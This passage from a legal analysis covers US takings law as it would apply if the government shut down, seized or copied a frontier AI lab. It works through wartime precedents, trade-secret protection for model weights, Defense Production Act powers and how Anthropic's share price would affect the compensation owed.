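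Asking the court to cancel the order made sense. The Supreme Court has noted that the usual remedy for an arbitrary order is an injunction, and that compensation is for lawful takings. Legion would also have struggled to win compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel plate cheaply, but lost the benefit of it when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output during the First World War. The Court held that the government had taken the steel but only frustrated the contract, so it owed the buyer nothing.

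Anthropic itself has six years to bring a takings claim, but it would probably lose. Officials never ran the company or used the models in its place, and most of its products stayed on sale. The models were off for less than three weeks, and in 2002 the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking. Anthropic would also have difficulty showing lasting damage, because its valuation rose by more than half between its May funding round and its November share sale.

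### Closing a lab

A permanent shutdown would cost investors far more, but the nearest precedent favors the government. In October 1942, the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to stop operating within 60 days. Copper and skilled copper miners were scarce, and the board hoped the gold miners would move to copper mines. It exempted small mines, and it did not occupy the others or make their owners sell machinery. It revoked the order in June 1945. The owners sued for their lost income and won in the lower court. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), calling the losses "incidental to the Government's lawful regulation", even though fewer miners had moved than the board had hoped.

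A government that wanted researchers and computing power for a state project could copy this order fairly closely. It could stop private labs from training models and hope that their staff would take government jobs. Its legal position would be weaker if it conscripted the staff or made the labs hand over their computers, since the Court stressed that the 1942 order had done neither. The Court also described the restrictions as temporary, so *Central Eureka* gives less support for a permanent ban without compensation. Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that the government owed the mine owners compensation because closing the mines had much the same practical effect as occupying them.

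If the government wanted to destroy a lab's models without paying for them, it would rely on the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952). In December 1941, the US Army took control of oil companies' terminals in Manila and destroyed them as Japanese troops were entering the city. After the war, the government paid for the oil and vehicles that the Army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. The Court held by seven votes to two that the government owed nothing for them, because the Army had destroyed them to keep them from the enemy and had not taken them for its own use. Justice Douglas objected that the companies had lost their property to help win the war, so the public should bear the cost.

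*Caltex* would fit best if officials deleted model weights while a foreign state was stealing them, and less well if they closed a company because its next model might be dangerous in a few years. The Court relied on an old rule about imminent peril that lets a city pull down houses in the path of a fire without paying for them. It recalled that half of London burned in 1666 after the Lord Mayor refused to demolish forty wooden houses for fear of being sued.

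Proof that a model was dangerous would therefore help the government a great deal. In *Hadacheck*, the city could ban the brickyard because its smoke and dust bothered the neighbors, and a model that helped people build biological weapons would be much worse. Musser points out that governments can sometimes take property without payment in an emergency, and that states have traditionally had more freedom when they regulate to protect public health. But if a court applied the *Lucas* rule to a company that had lost everything, the government would have to show that existing law already prohibited what the company was doing, and a declaration by Congress that the model was harmful would not be enough.

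The parties would also dispute the facts. In June, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that other companies' models could find the same software flaws. But judges often defer to the executive on national security, and in a later case a government lawyer would quote Anthropic's own statement, in which the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process.

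Danger is a much weaker defense if the government keeps the model. Suppose officials closed a lab because its model was too dangerous for private hands, then copied the weights and ran them in a state project. They would have taken the property for public use, as the government did when it ran Pewee's mine. The Court in *Caltex* distinguished older cases in which the Army had seized equipment to use it. The danger might reduce the amount owed, since few buyers would pay much for a model they could not lawfully sell, but the government would still have to pay.

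### Reserving chips and compelling supply

The compensation a government owes for reserving advanced chips depends on who has them when the order arrives. If it takes chips that a lab has already installed, it must pay for them as personal property, like the raisins in *Horne*. It may also have to pay if it freezes the chips in place. A court held that the government had taken stocks of silk when it froze them in their owners' hands until it was ready to requisition them. That case is described in the US Court of Claims' decision in *Central Eureka Mining Company v. United States*, which the Supreme Court reversed in the gold mine case. The reversal makes the silk case a less secure precedent, but the silk owners had a stronger claim than the gold miners because the government was holding the silk for its own use.

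If the government claimed Nvidia's output for the next two years, it would have to pay Nvidia, but a lab that had ordered chips and not yet received them would be in the same position as the steel buyer in *Omnia*. A lab with a lease on a particular data center might have a stronger claim to compensation. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the government took over the electricity supply at Niagara Falls, and a paper mill lost water that it had a right to draw from the power company's canal. The Supreme Court held that the right to the water was property and that the government had taken it.

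A lab that could not get new chips would find it hard to win under the other tests. It could still earn money with the computers it had, so it would not have lost everything. It could hardly claim to be surprised either, because the Defense Production Act has let presidents direct scarce supplies since 1950. The board's priority orders had also stopped the gold mines from buying new machinery before it closed them, but the mines sued only over the closure.

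The president can use the Defense Production Act to direct supplies, compel contracts and put government orders ahead of a company's other orders, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude model on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein thinks the government could reasonably argue for removing restrictions from the contract, but would have a weaker argument for making the company retrain the model, which looks more like demanding a new product. Congress must also renew the Act regularly, and the extension in force when he wrote ran through September 2026.

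A company that supplies the government under the Act is paid as a seller. Under the regulations, the company may refuse an order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale and payment, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. It may not charge the government more than it charges other customers for comparable orders. Anthropic would therefore receive roughly its normal price for the use of its models. It would get nothing extra if private customers left because the government had used up its computing capacity, and its shareholders would get nothing directly. The original Act also let the president requisition property in return for just compensation, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

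The Act protects a company from liability for damages that result from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid, so a hospital or bank that lost access to Claude could not sue Anthropic for breaking its contract. But this protection does not oblige the government to cover the company's costs. Chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under the Act later paid $180 million to settle lawsuits by veterans who blamed it for their illnesses. Two of the companies asked the government to reimburse them, and in *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996) the Supreme Court ruled that it did not have to. A lab that had to supply a model without its usual safeguards could likewise have to pay damages without reimbursement if the model then hurt someone.

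## Deciding what to take: shares, business, models or computers

A government that accepts it must pay can still change how much it owes by choosing what to take. It could take all of a lab's shares, or take the working business and leave the company as a shell. It could also copy the model weights and training methods and let the company keep using its own, or take only the data centers and chips.

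| What the government takes | What it gets | What the owners keep | What sets the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the shares | The whole company, including its debts and lawsuits | Nothing | Market value of the shares |
| The operating business | Models, computers, customers and the contracts it wants | A shell company with its cash and any debts left behind | Market value of the business as a going concern |
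| A copy of the weights and training methods | The current models and a start on the next ones | The business and their own copy | Loss in market value of the trade secrets |
| Data centers and chips | Computing power | Models, and customers if they can find other computers | Market value of the property, or rent if the government will give it back |

Taking the shares is simplest, because the company keeps its contracts, staff and bank accounts and only the owners change. But the government also takes on whatever the company owes. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, describes labs' commitments to buy billions or tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

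If the government takes the business instead, it can leave the debts with the company, but it has to pay more than it would for the shares. Suppose a business is worth $1,000 and the company owes lenders $200, so its shares are worth $800. The government pays the company $1,000 for the business, the company repays the lenders, and the shareholders still get $800. Shareholders may do worse if the company has promised to buy computing power for years ahead. The company would still owe the money but would have no models to run, and the government might argue that this loss was not part of what it took.

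### When the government owes for the business

An operating business is usually worth more than its buildings and machines would sell for separately. The difference is called going-concern value, and it may make up most of an AI lab's price. A government can often avoid paying for going-concern value by taking only property the business uses.

In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government did not owe compensation for a business it had destroyed incidentally by taking land. The government had taken 440 acres in Maryland for a weapons testing ground and paid the owners $76,000 for the land. The owners had grown and canned a special grade of corn there, and they could not start again elsewhere because the testing ground also covered the other land suited to it. They sued for another $100,000 for the lost business and got nothing, although a War Department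 representative had publicly promised to cover all losses. The price of the land could, however, reflect how well it suited the business.

The owners did better in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). The Army took over a family's laundry in Omaha in November 1942 and used it to wash soldiers' clothes until March 1946. Most of the 180 employees stayed and one of the main owners went on managing the plant, but the company had to stop serving its regular customers. A jury awarded it rent of $70,000 a year, plus about $46,000 for damage to the plant, but nothing for the customers it had lost. The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that the government also owed whatever the temporary use of the company's customer routes was worth, and sent the case back to a lower court to decide the amount.

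The Army had no use for those customers, but the Court considered the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. It reasoned that someone who loses a building for good can usually move the business and keep most of its customers. But the Army might return the laundry's plant in any year, and if the laundry had bought another, it might have ended up with two. Justice Douglas objected in dissent that the government would have owed nothing for the routes if it had taken the plant permanently for the Army's own use.

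That oddity would matter to a state AI project that wanted a lab's data centers for one long training run. If the government took them for two years and the lab could not serve its customers during that time, it might owe rent and some compensation for the lost customers. If it took them permanently, it would have to pay for the chips, but *Mitchell* suggests that it would owe nothing for the lost customers, even if no other chips were available. If the lab leased its data centers, the government would also have to pay the landlord for anything it took from the landlord. If it took the data centers for only part of the lease term, the lab's moving costs could count toward the rent the government owed, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1945 when the government took over part of a warehouse that General Motors was leasing.

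A government that takes a business and plans to keep running it must pay for its going-concern value, even if the taking is permanent. The Court in *Kimball Laundry* gave the example of a public utility, whose former owner cannot profitably build a second network to compete with the first. If officials took Anthropic's models, computers and customer accounts and kept selling Claude, they would owe compensation for the customers too. They probably could not avoid paying by cutting the customers off a month later, because the company would have lost them either way.

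A lab can have going-concern value even if it loses money. The Court said that a buyer might pay for an unprofitable firm's customers, and that money spent on winning them could be evidence of their value. But the owner has to prove with solid evidence that going-concern value exists, whereas courts assume that land and buildings are worth something. The Court also thought people were more likely to keep wanting clean laundry than to keep using the same laundry company. If customers could easily switch to another lab's model, government lawyers would likewise argue that people are more likely to keep using AI than to stay with the same lab.

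### Why weights count as trade secrets

A trade secret is information that gives a business an advantage because its competitors do not have it. Musser explains that AI companies depend on this protection partly because copyright requires a human author, and a mathematical training process produces the weights. Patents also fall short because they cover inventions specific enough to describe in an application, while much of the progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power and practical know-how. Secrecy can protect all of these, as long as it lasts. A developer that has published a model's weights for anyone to download has no trade secret in them for the government to take.

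Trade secrets count as property under the Takings Clause, at least where state law treats them as property. That was the holding of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* in 1984. Companies that wanted to sell pesticides had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their research data, and the agency could use one company's data when it considered a rival's application. Whether this was a taking depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto handed the data over:

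- Before October 22, 1972, the law on pesticides made no promise of secrecy, so Monsanto had no claim.
- From then until September 30, 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets and the law promised to protect them. Using or disclosing these data against that promise would be a taking unless Monsanto received adequate compensation.
- From October 1, 1978, the law told companies how the agency might use and disclose their data, so they had no claim if they submitted it anyway.

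Congress might therefore try to get weights cheaply by requiring labs to deposit a copy in return for a licence, and stating in the law that the government could use that copy. This would work best for models not yet trained. For existing models, the lab would argue that the government was making it give up property for permission to sell its own product, which the Court refused to allow in the raisin case. Musser notes that scholars disagree about whether a clear warning is enough.

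The tobacco companies that challenged the Massachusetts disclosure law won on a similar argument in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002), the appeals court found that the state offered the companies no substantial benefit for their ingredient lists, and that the possible public health gains were too speculative to justify the burden. Musser adds that the law provided no way to compensate the companies. In *Monsanto*, by contrast, the Supreme Court refused to block the federal law because the company could sue the United States for compensation afterwards. If the federal government copied a lab's weights, the lab would probably also have to sue for money rather than get a court to order the copy returned.

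The closest case involving an AI company concerns training data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data behind their models, covering 12 topics. Anthropic and OpenAI complied, according to LawAI. xAI published a limited summary and sued, arguing among other things that the law took its trade secrets without compensation. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. He accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets but found xAI's claim too abstract. The company had not said that its datasets were unique or that its data-cleaning methods were distinctive (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their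 training data?*, 2026).

That ruling came early in the case and may not last, but it points to a problem for any lab seeking compensation for its training methods. Weights are easy to identify because they are files with a known owner and date, but the methods are spread across code, records of failed experiments and the memories of staff. To be paid for them, the lab would have to identify which parts its rivals do not already know.

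### What a copy costs when the company keeps its own

If the government copies a lab's weights, the lab can still sell the model, but it would have a good argument that it had lost its property. In *Monsanto*, the Court said that the owner of a trade secret loses its property interest once others are allowed to use the secret, even if the data remain useful to the owner, because the secret's value lies in having something that competitors lack.

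The government could use that last point in its favor. If it kept the copy secret and used it only for defense work, OpenAI and Google would be no closer to having Anthropic's model, so Anthropic would keep most of its advantage. Justice O'Connor, who dissented in part, similarly distinguished publishing Monsanto's data from using it inside the agency. She observed that internal use might hurt the company in the United States but would not affect its position in foreign markets.

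Suppose a model would earn its developer $10 billion in profit over the rest of its life, including $1 billion from government customers. If the government copies the weights and stops paying for access, the developer's loss is $1 billion plus an allowance for the greater risk of a leak. If the government also lets rivals sell the model, the developer could lose most of the other $9 billion. Even in the first case, the developer might claim close to $10 billion because its secret is no longer exclusive. A court would probably reject that claim, because the developer would also keep the $9 billion in profit. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court described the loss as a fall in the data's market value. A more likely measure is the fee the developer would have charged to license the government to run its own copy, much as the laundry received rent.

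A copy could therefore cost far less than the company, provided the government keeps it to itself. Doing so would be difficult in a joint project where engineers from several labs worked on the same code, because each lab would be giving its secrets to its competitors. The copy would also fall behind the frontier, within about three months in jhallard's view. To stay at the frontier, the government would have to keep copying new models or learn to build its own.

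### Patents

Patents have their own compensation system. Under section 1498 of Title 28 of the US Code, the federal government and contractors working for it with its consent can use a patented invention without the owner's permission. The owner cannot stop the use but can sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation", which is usually a royalty. The owner may not also have a constitutional claim. Musser cites a 2006 appeals court ruling that rejected one, although the Supreme Court's later remark about patents in *Horne* points the other way. The owner can recover under the statute either way, so the dispute would matter mainly if Congress narrowed the statute.

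The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further. It revoked patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, barred new ones, and promised just compensation. In the 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission paid $300,000 to Enrico Fermi and his colleagues for their patent on slowing neutrons, and $400,000 to Glenn Seaborg and three others for their work on plutonium. In today's money, each award was worth only a few million dollars. The 1954 version of the Act required the commission to consider how much federal research money had contributed to an invention, and allowed it to consider what the owner had spent on developing it. A similar law for AI could pay investors well below what they expected to earn, but it would cover only a small part of what makes a lab valuable.

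### Staff who can leave

No option in the table includes the staff. A government that buys a company takes over its employment contracts, but it cannot make people stay, because the Thirteenth Amendment bars forced labor. jhallard writes that a handful of researchers can make the difference between a leading lab and an average one, and that California's lack of non-compete agreements lets them move between labs at will. Many are already rich and care about what their work is for. In jhallard's imagined takeover, three or four important people leave within a month, the rest lose time to reorganization, and the government ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind.

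Trade secret law would do little to stop departing staff from taking their knowledge elsewhere. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had hired xAI staff and encouraged them to steal secrets. She held that asking new employees about their past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

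The government may therefore pay for value it soon loses. Suppose a lab is worth $100 billion to a private buyer who can keep the researchers, but only $60 billion to a state agency that cannot. Both sides could cite *Kimball Laundry*. The government would quote the rule that it owes only for value one owner can transfer to another, and the Court's remark that good management loses its effect unless new managers keep up the effort. The owners would reply that the price depends on what an ordinary buyer would pay, and that the Court warned against assuming that buyer has the taker's special advantages. It would be odd to assume the buyer has the taker's special disadvantages instead. The owners seem to have the better argument, so the government would pay $100 billion for something worth $60 billion to it, and any retention bonuses would be extra.

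A different problem arises if the founders use their compensation to start a new lab and hire their old colleagues. The Court saw no reason for a government that takes only a firm's premises to pay for going-concern value, just as a buyer would have no reason to pay for it without the seller's promise not to compete. If the owners remained free to rebuild, the government could argue that they had kept part of what it was paying for. It could forbid them to compete, but then it would have to pay for everything they had built.

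### An AI unit inside a larger company

Taking Google DeepMind, Meta's AI unit or xAI would mean taking part of a larger company, which might be worth less without it. Under land law, if the government takes part of a farm, it must also pay for any fall in the value of the rest, for example because the farmer can no longer reach a field. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *United States v. Miller* (1943), and courts often apply it by comparing the value of the whole property before the taking with the value of what remains.

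Suppose a technology group is worth $1,000 billion with its AI unit and would be worth $800 billion without it. The government owes $200 billion under the before-and-after method. The unit might have sold for only $150 billion on its own. The other $50 billion is damage to the rest of the group, which must now buy models for its search engine from a competitor. Letting the group keep using the unit's models under licence would cost the government very little, but it might raise the value of the remaining group to $840 billion and so reduce the compensation by $40 billion, to $160 billion.

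The government would argue that it owes nothing for the damage. It would say that the search engine's lost profits are a side effect, like the lost corn business in *Mitchell*, and that the AI unit is a separate business rather than part of the same property as the search engine. Alphabet could answer fairly well that its AI models, computers and products are closely connected. SpaceX would find it harder to show that losing xAI had damaged its rocket business.

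The before-and-after method could also work against the owners. Under *Miller*, a benefit to the remaining land can reduce the payment. If an AI unit were losing so much money that investors would value the group at $1,000 billion with or without it, the method would set the payment at zero, even if another company would have paid $150 billion for the unit. The owners would then ask for the unit's separate market value.

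Nobody can observe what the group would be worth without the unit. The fall in its share price on the day of the announcement is an unreliable measure of the unit's value, because the new price would include the compensation investors expected. If they were confident of receiving the full $200 billion, the group's shares might not fall at all. A $100 billion fall in their total value might mean that the unit was worth $100 billion and investors expected nothing for it, or that it was worth $200 billion and they expected half.

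## Fixing the valuation date and the legal standard of value

When the US government takes property, it owes what the owner lost, even if the government gained much more. Courts normally measure the loss by the property's fair market value on the day of the taking. A frontier AI lab might be worth far more to a government that fears a foreign rival than to any private buyer, but the owners cannot charge for the difference. They also get nothing extra for valuing the company more highly than the market does. A shareholder who refuses to sell at $120 because she expects $1,000 in five years will receive $120 if that is the market price.

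Market value also leaves out some costs. A New York University law review comment, *United States v. Fuller*, lists moving costs, legal fees and lost profits among them. Shareholders would have no moving costs, so their main uncompensated cost would probably be legal fees.

### What the price leaves out

Courts sometimes award less than the market price because the government's own plans can raise that price. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Miller* (1943). A federal dam project in California was going to flood a railway line, so the government needed land for a new one. Surveyors had staked out routes by March 1936, and a settlement called Boomtown grew up on what had been mostly brushland. The government committed itself to the project in August 1937 and took a strip of Boomtown in December 1938.

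The owners wanted the full market value as of December 1938. The Court denied them any increase since August 1937 that came from the likelihood of the taking, because buyers who paid more for that reason were only guessing what the government would have to pay. Three owners had already received $850 each based on the government's estimate. The jury awarded them less, so they had to return the excess.

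In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same idea to wartime shortages. Cors bought a worn-out tug from the Coast Guard for $2,875 in March 1942 and spent about $5,700 repairing it. The government requisitioned it that October to heat fuel oil for warships. It offered him $9,000, he asked for $20,000, and a lower court awarded $15,500, of which $5,000 came from wartime conditions. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the government need not pay a price that "its demand alone has created", which the Court called hold-up value. Cors could be compensated for any increase due to his repairs or to a general rise in prices, but the lower court had not separated these from the effect of the government's need for ships.

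*Olson v. United States* (1934) limits what owners can claim for potential uses of their property. The government had taken the right to flood land around a lake in Minnesota, and the owners sought payment for the land's value as a reservoir for power companies. The Supreme Court refused because no private buyer was likely to assemble the rights from so many owners without the power of eminent domain. A future use counts only if it is reasonably probable. The owners of an AI lab therefore cannot claim the value of AGI merely because AGI is possible, though they can claim whatever buyers would reasonably pay today for the chance of it.

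Owners can sometimes be paid for an expectation they have no legal right to enforce. In *Almota Farmers Elevator & Warehouse Co. v. United States* (1973), a company had run a grain elevator since 1919 on land leased from a railway, and its current lease had seven and a half years left. The government wanted to value the company's buildings as if their use would end with the lease. The railway was free to refuse a renewal, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government must also pay for the expected renewal because a buyer would have paid for it.

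### When takeover news moves the share price

Suppose a lab's shares trade at $120 when a newspaper reports that the White House is drafting a takeover bill. The shares fall to $80 because investors fear being underpaid, and three months later the government takes the company. The owners would have a good claim to more than $80. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that compensation should exclude any increase or decrease in value caused by the government project itself. Otherwise, a government could reduce what it owes for a property by threatening to take it.

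But the owners could not simply claim $120. If other technology shares fell by a tenth over the same three months, the lab's shares would probably have fallen too, and $108 might be fairer. That comparison is imperfect, because a plan to nationalize one lab would also frighten investors in the others. Anthropic's shares fell from $97.17 at their first close to a low of $73.85 the following week without any announced takeover. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) notes that technology shares had been falling generally, and that investors were debating the company's growth, its spending and proposals to slow some AI development. If a takeover plan had leaked in the same week, each side could have found an expert to support its account of the fall.

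The government might also argue that no project existed until Congress passed a law, and that any earlier fall in value was ordinary political risk. *Miller* gives this some support, since the cut-off there was the date when the government was committed to the project, well after the surveyors had arrived. But the owners in *Miller* wanted to keep an increase in value, while owners here would be seeking compensation for a fall. Rumours of a plan can cause most of that fall before the government commits to it, so a strict cut-off would leave owners to bear a loss that the plan had caused.

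If investors instead expect the Treasury to pay $150 a share to avoid lawsuits, the price might rise from $120 to $145. Under *Miller*, the government would still owe about $120, and anyone who bought at $145 would lose about $25 a share. Any other rule would be circular, since the expectation of a high award would raise the price, and the higher price would then raise the award. Under *Cors*, the government could also deduct any increase caused by its own rush to obtain AI for a state project, but not one caused by growing demand from businesses worldwide.

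A harder dispute would arise if the government took the labs one at a time. Suppose it takes OpenAI, Anthropic's shares rise because it has lost a competitor, and six months later the government decides to take Anthropic too. Under *Miller*, Anthropic's owners could keep the increase if their company was outside the original plan, but not if it was probably inside it from the start. *Cors* is less favorable to them because it calls for deducting any increase due to the earlier taking of similar vessels, but those requisitions all belonged to one wartime program. A Congress that expected to take several labs could guard against paying for such increases by naming all of them in the first law.

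### When the price depends on contracts or permission

The government can lower a lab's value without taking anything, for instance by ending a contract or restricting what the lab may train. How far a court should take that into account depends largely on *United States v. Fuller*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on the same day as *Almota*. The government was taking part of an Arizona cattle ranch. The land was worth more because the ranchers had permits to graze cattle on nearby federal land, which the government could revoke without paying. The Court held, five to four, that the ranchers could not be paid for the extra value, although it accepted that a buyer might consider it.

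The Supreme Court reasoned that the government generally need not pay for value that it created or could lawfully have destroyed without using eminent domain. It added that nobody should push this principle to its logical conclusion. Justice Stewart was the only justice in the majority in both cases. The best way to reconcile the decisions is to note that a private railway controlled the grain company's renewal, whereas the government controlled the ranchers' permits.

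On this view, a lab could expect payment for the rest of a signed federal contract, but not much for the chance of renewal. That chance can also disappear quickly. After the government blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, the Defense Department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models, as Roytburg reported in June.

Permission to keep training would affect the price far more. Imagine a lab that would be worth $1,000 billion if it could keep training larger models and $300 billion if Congress banned large training runs. Investors think there is a one in four chance of a ban, so they value the lab at $825 billion:

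0.75 × $1,000 billion + 0.25 × $300 billion = $825 billion

If the government then takes the lab, it could argue that it owes only $300 billion. Congress could probably have imposed the ban without compensating anyone, and under *Fuller* the government does not have to pay for value it could lawfully have destroyed. The hypothetical buyer must therefore assume strict but lawful regulation, and would pay no more than $300 billion. Otherwise, the public would be paying investors for value that exists only because Congress did not impose the ban.

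The owners would reply that they are owed $825 billion, because buyers have already allowed for the one in four chance of a ban and it would be wrong to treat the ban as certain. Most property would be worth much less if it were valued under the harshest lawful rules. A town might be able to ban new building on a field without paying the farmer, but if building was still allowed when the town took the field, a buyer would have paid more for it. The owners would also point out that the ranchers in *Fuller* wanted to be paid for the use of public land, whereas a lab trains models on computers that it owns or rents from private companies.

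The owners seem to have the better argument under present law. Their argument would be weaker if Congress first required a licence for large training runs and stated that the government could revoke it at any time without payment, because the licence would then be much more like a grazing permit. A ban that Congress passed for safety reasons, without planning a takeover, would also legitimately lower the price. But if officials planned the ban as the first step of a takeover, *Reynolds* suggests that a court should ignore the resulting fall in price. Evidence of officials' intent in internal memos and emails could therefore change the compensation by hundreds of billions of dollars.

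### Two weeks of Anthropic's share price

Even without such disputes, the choice of date could change the cost by hundreds of billions of dollars. The offer price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). By December 3, the shares had risen 46 percent to $121.04 (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21*). The table multiplies each price by 18 billion shares, the number implied by ABC News's valuations for the first day of trading. The November 20 closing price comes from *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

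| Moment in 2026 | Share price | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, November 18 | $83.00 | $1.49 trillion |
| First close, November 19 | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion |
| Second close, November 20 | $88.91 | $1.60 trillion |
| Low in the following week | $73.85 | $1.33 trillion |
| Close, November 30 | $106.45 | $1.92 trillion |
| Close, December 3 | $121.04 | $2.18 trillion |

The cost of taking the whole company would have risen by about $0.68 trillion between the offer and the close on December 3. Smaller differences in timing would also matter. According to *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), a Chinese business news report by 每日经济新闻, the shares reached a record $124.17 on December 4 and then fell to $114.44 by 9:47 a.m., 17 minutes after US markets normally open. That fall reduced the company's market value by about $175 billion.

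The number of shares is almost as uncertain as the price. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), a November 10 filing put the shares outstanding after the offering at 13.09 billion. Staff options and stock awards would bring the total to 15.9 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *How to Read an AI Headline* (2026) reports that the same price range had produced headline values from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion, depending on the share count. The top figure implies 18 billion shares, so the usual headline value is "fully diluted", meaning it also counts shares the company has promised but not yet issued.

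At the December 3 price, 13.09 billion shares would be worth $1.58 trillion, about $0.6 trillion less than the headline value. That share count is slightly too low, partly because Anthropic (2026) reported in its closing announcement that it had sold 302 million more shares in the offering than the November 10 filing assumed. But a count of 18 billion is too high for a buyout at the full share price, because people with options must pay to use them. An option to buy a share for $20 is worth about $101 when the share trades at $121, so the government should pay $101 for it. A takeover law would need to specify which shares, options and awards it covers before compensation could be calculated.

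### Choosing a fairer date

If the law used the price on the day of the taking, officials could wait for it to fall. Taking Anthropic at its November low would have cost $0.85 trillion less than taking it at the close on December 3. A takeover law could reduce this risk by using an average price, the last price before the first announcement, or an independent appraisal. Courts would still have the final say on what compensation is just, so Congress could not use any of these methods to force owners to accept less.

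An average makes it harder for either side to profit from a single day's price, and British nationalization laws have used such averages. The four closing prices in the table average about $103, or $1.86 trillion for the company. But an average can be out of date. If a lab announced a major breakthrough on the last day of a three-month period, the owners would receive almost nothing for it. Anthropic had completed only ten trading days by December 3, so a three-month average was not yet possible.

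An average would also dilute gains that owners are entitled to. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 index on December 21, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) explains that funds tracking the index will have to buy the stock. If their buying raises the price, the government would have no ground for deducting an increase it did not cause. A long average would include many days of lower prices from before the increase.

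Using the last price before the first announcement removes both the fall caused by takeover fears and the rise caused by hopes of a generous buyout. But it can be hard to decide what counts as the announcement. If it was Sanders's bill in June 2026, the last price for Anthropic would be the $965 billion valuation from its private funding round in May, less than half its value on December 3. A court would be unlikely to accept that price for a takeover in December, because the bill demanded shares as a tax and did not propose to buy the whole company, and much of the later increase had nothing to do with the bill. The law could instead name the day the government first published its own plan, and adjust the price for later movements in technology shares.

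An independent appraiser can allow for all these things. Someone would have to appraise OpenAI and the AI units of larger companies in any case, because their shares don't trade. But appraisers disagree widely. The figures for Cors's tug ranged from $9,000 to $20,000, and in *Miller* the Court wrote that valuing property without recent sales involves "at best, a guess by informed persons". For a company worth $2 trillion, a 10 percent error would be $200 billion.

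For a listed lab, the best starting point seems to be the last share price before the government's announcement, adjusted for movements in the wider market. Real buyers paid that price, and neither side could easily have manipulated it. An appraiser could then check for unusual events, such as a sudden crash the day before.

### Paying for control, or discounting for size

A company that buys another usually pays more than the market price, because owning all the shares lets it replace the managers and change the strategy. The extra amount is called a control premium, and 30 percent would not be unusual. A premium of that size on Anthropic's value at the December 3 close would add about $650 billion to the compensation.

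Someone with 100 shares on Nasdaq never had control of the company and could have sold the shares only at the market price. The shareholders would argue that the government should pay for control as any other buyer would, but that price would reflect what the government gained rather than what the shareholders lost. Shareholders in an ordinary takeover can hold out for more. Eminent domain takes that power away, but the Court's objection to hold-up value suggests that they would not be paid for losing it.

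Under *Olson*, the government can also argue that a premium that depends on one buyer assembling all the shares should count only if a private takeover was reasonably probable. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) makes such a takeover look very unlikely, because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep control even if a private bidder bought every Class A share. Few bidders could raise $2 trillion. If anyone has a claim to a control premium, it would be the founders and the trust, although their special shares carry no right to profits.

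The argument for a premium is stronger if the government takes the whole operating business instead of the shares. The company then loses the business and the power to run it, so it can claim the price a single buyer would have paid for all of it. The owners would still have to show that such a buyer might exist, and that the price did not include savings that only the government could make.

Government lawyers might instead ask for a discount on the quoted price, because it comes from trading in a small part of the company and would fall sharply if everyone tried to sell at once. That is true but mostly irrelevant, because each owner is losing only their own shares, and someone with 100 shares could have sold them at the quoted price in seconds.

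Amazon is a harder case. Its notes converted into 1.84 billion Anthropic shares, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), while the public offering was for only 1.13 billion. Amazon could not have sold a stake that size in a day without pushing down the price. US estate tax rules allow a discount for large blocks of stock for this reason, and the government could ask for a similar one. Amazon would answer that fair market value assumes a seller who is not forced to sell, and that such a seller could spread the sales over a year or more.

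The private sale that accompanied Anthropic's public offering also helps Amazon. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other companies bought 313 million nonvoting shares for $26 billion. They paid the same $83 a share as the public, with no discount for buying in bulk or for lacking votes. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because most of the buyers also sell chips or computing power to Anthropic and may have had other reasons to pay full price. The government should pay every shareholder the same price per share unless it can show that a particular shareholder could not have sold at the market price even with time to do so.

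## Valuing a company whose price depends on AGI

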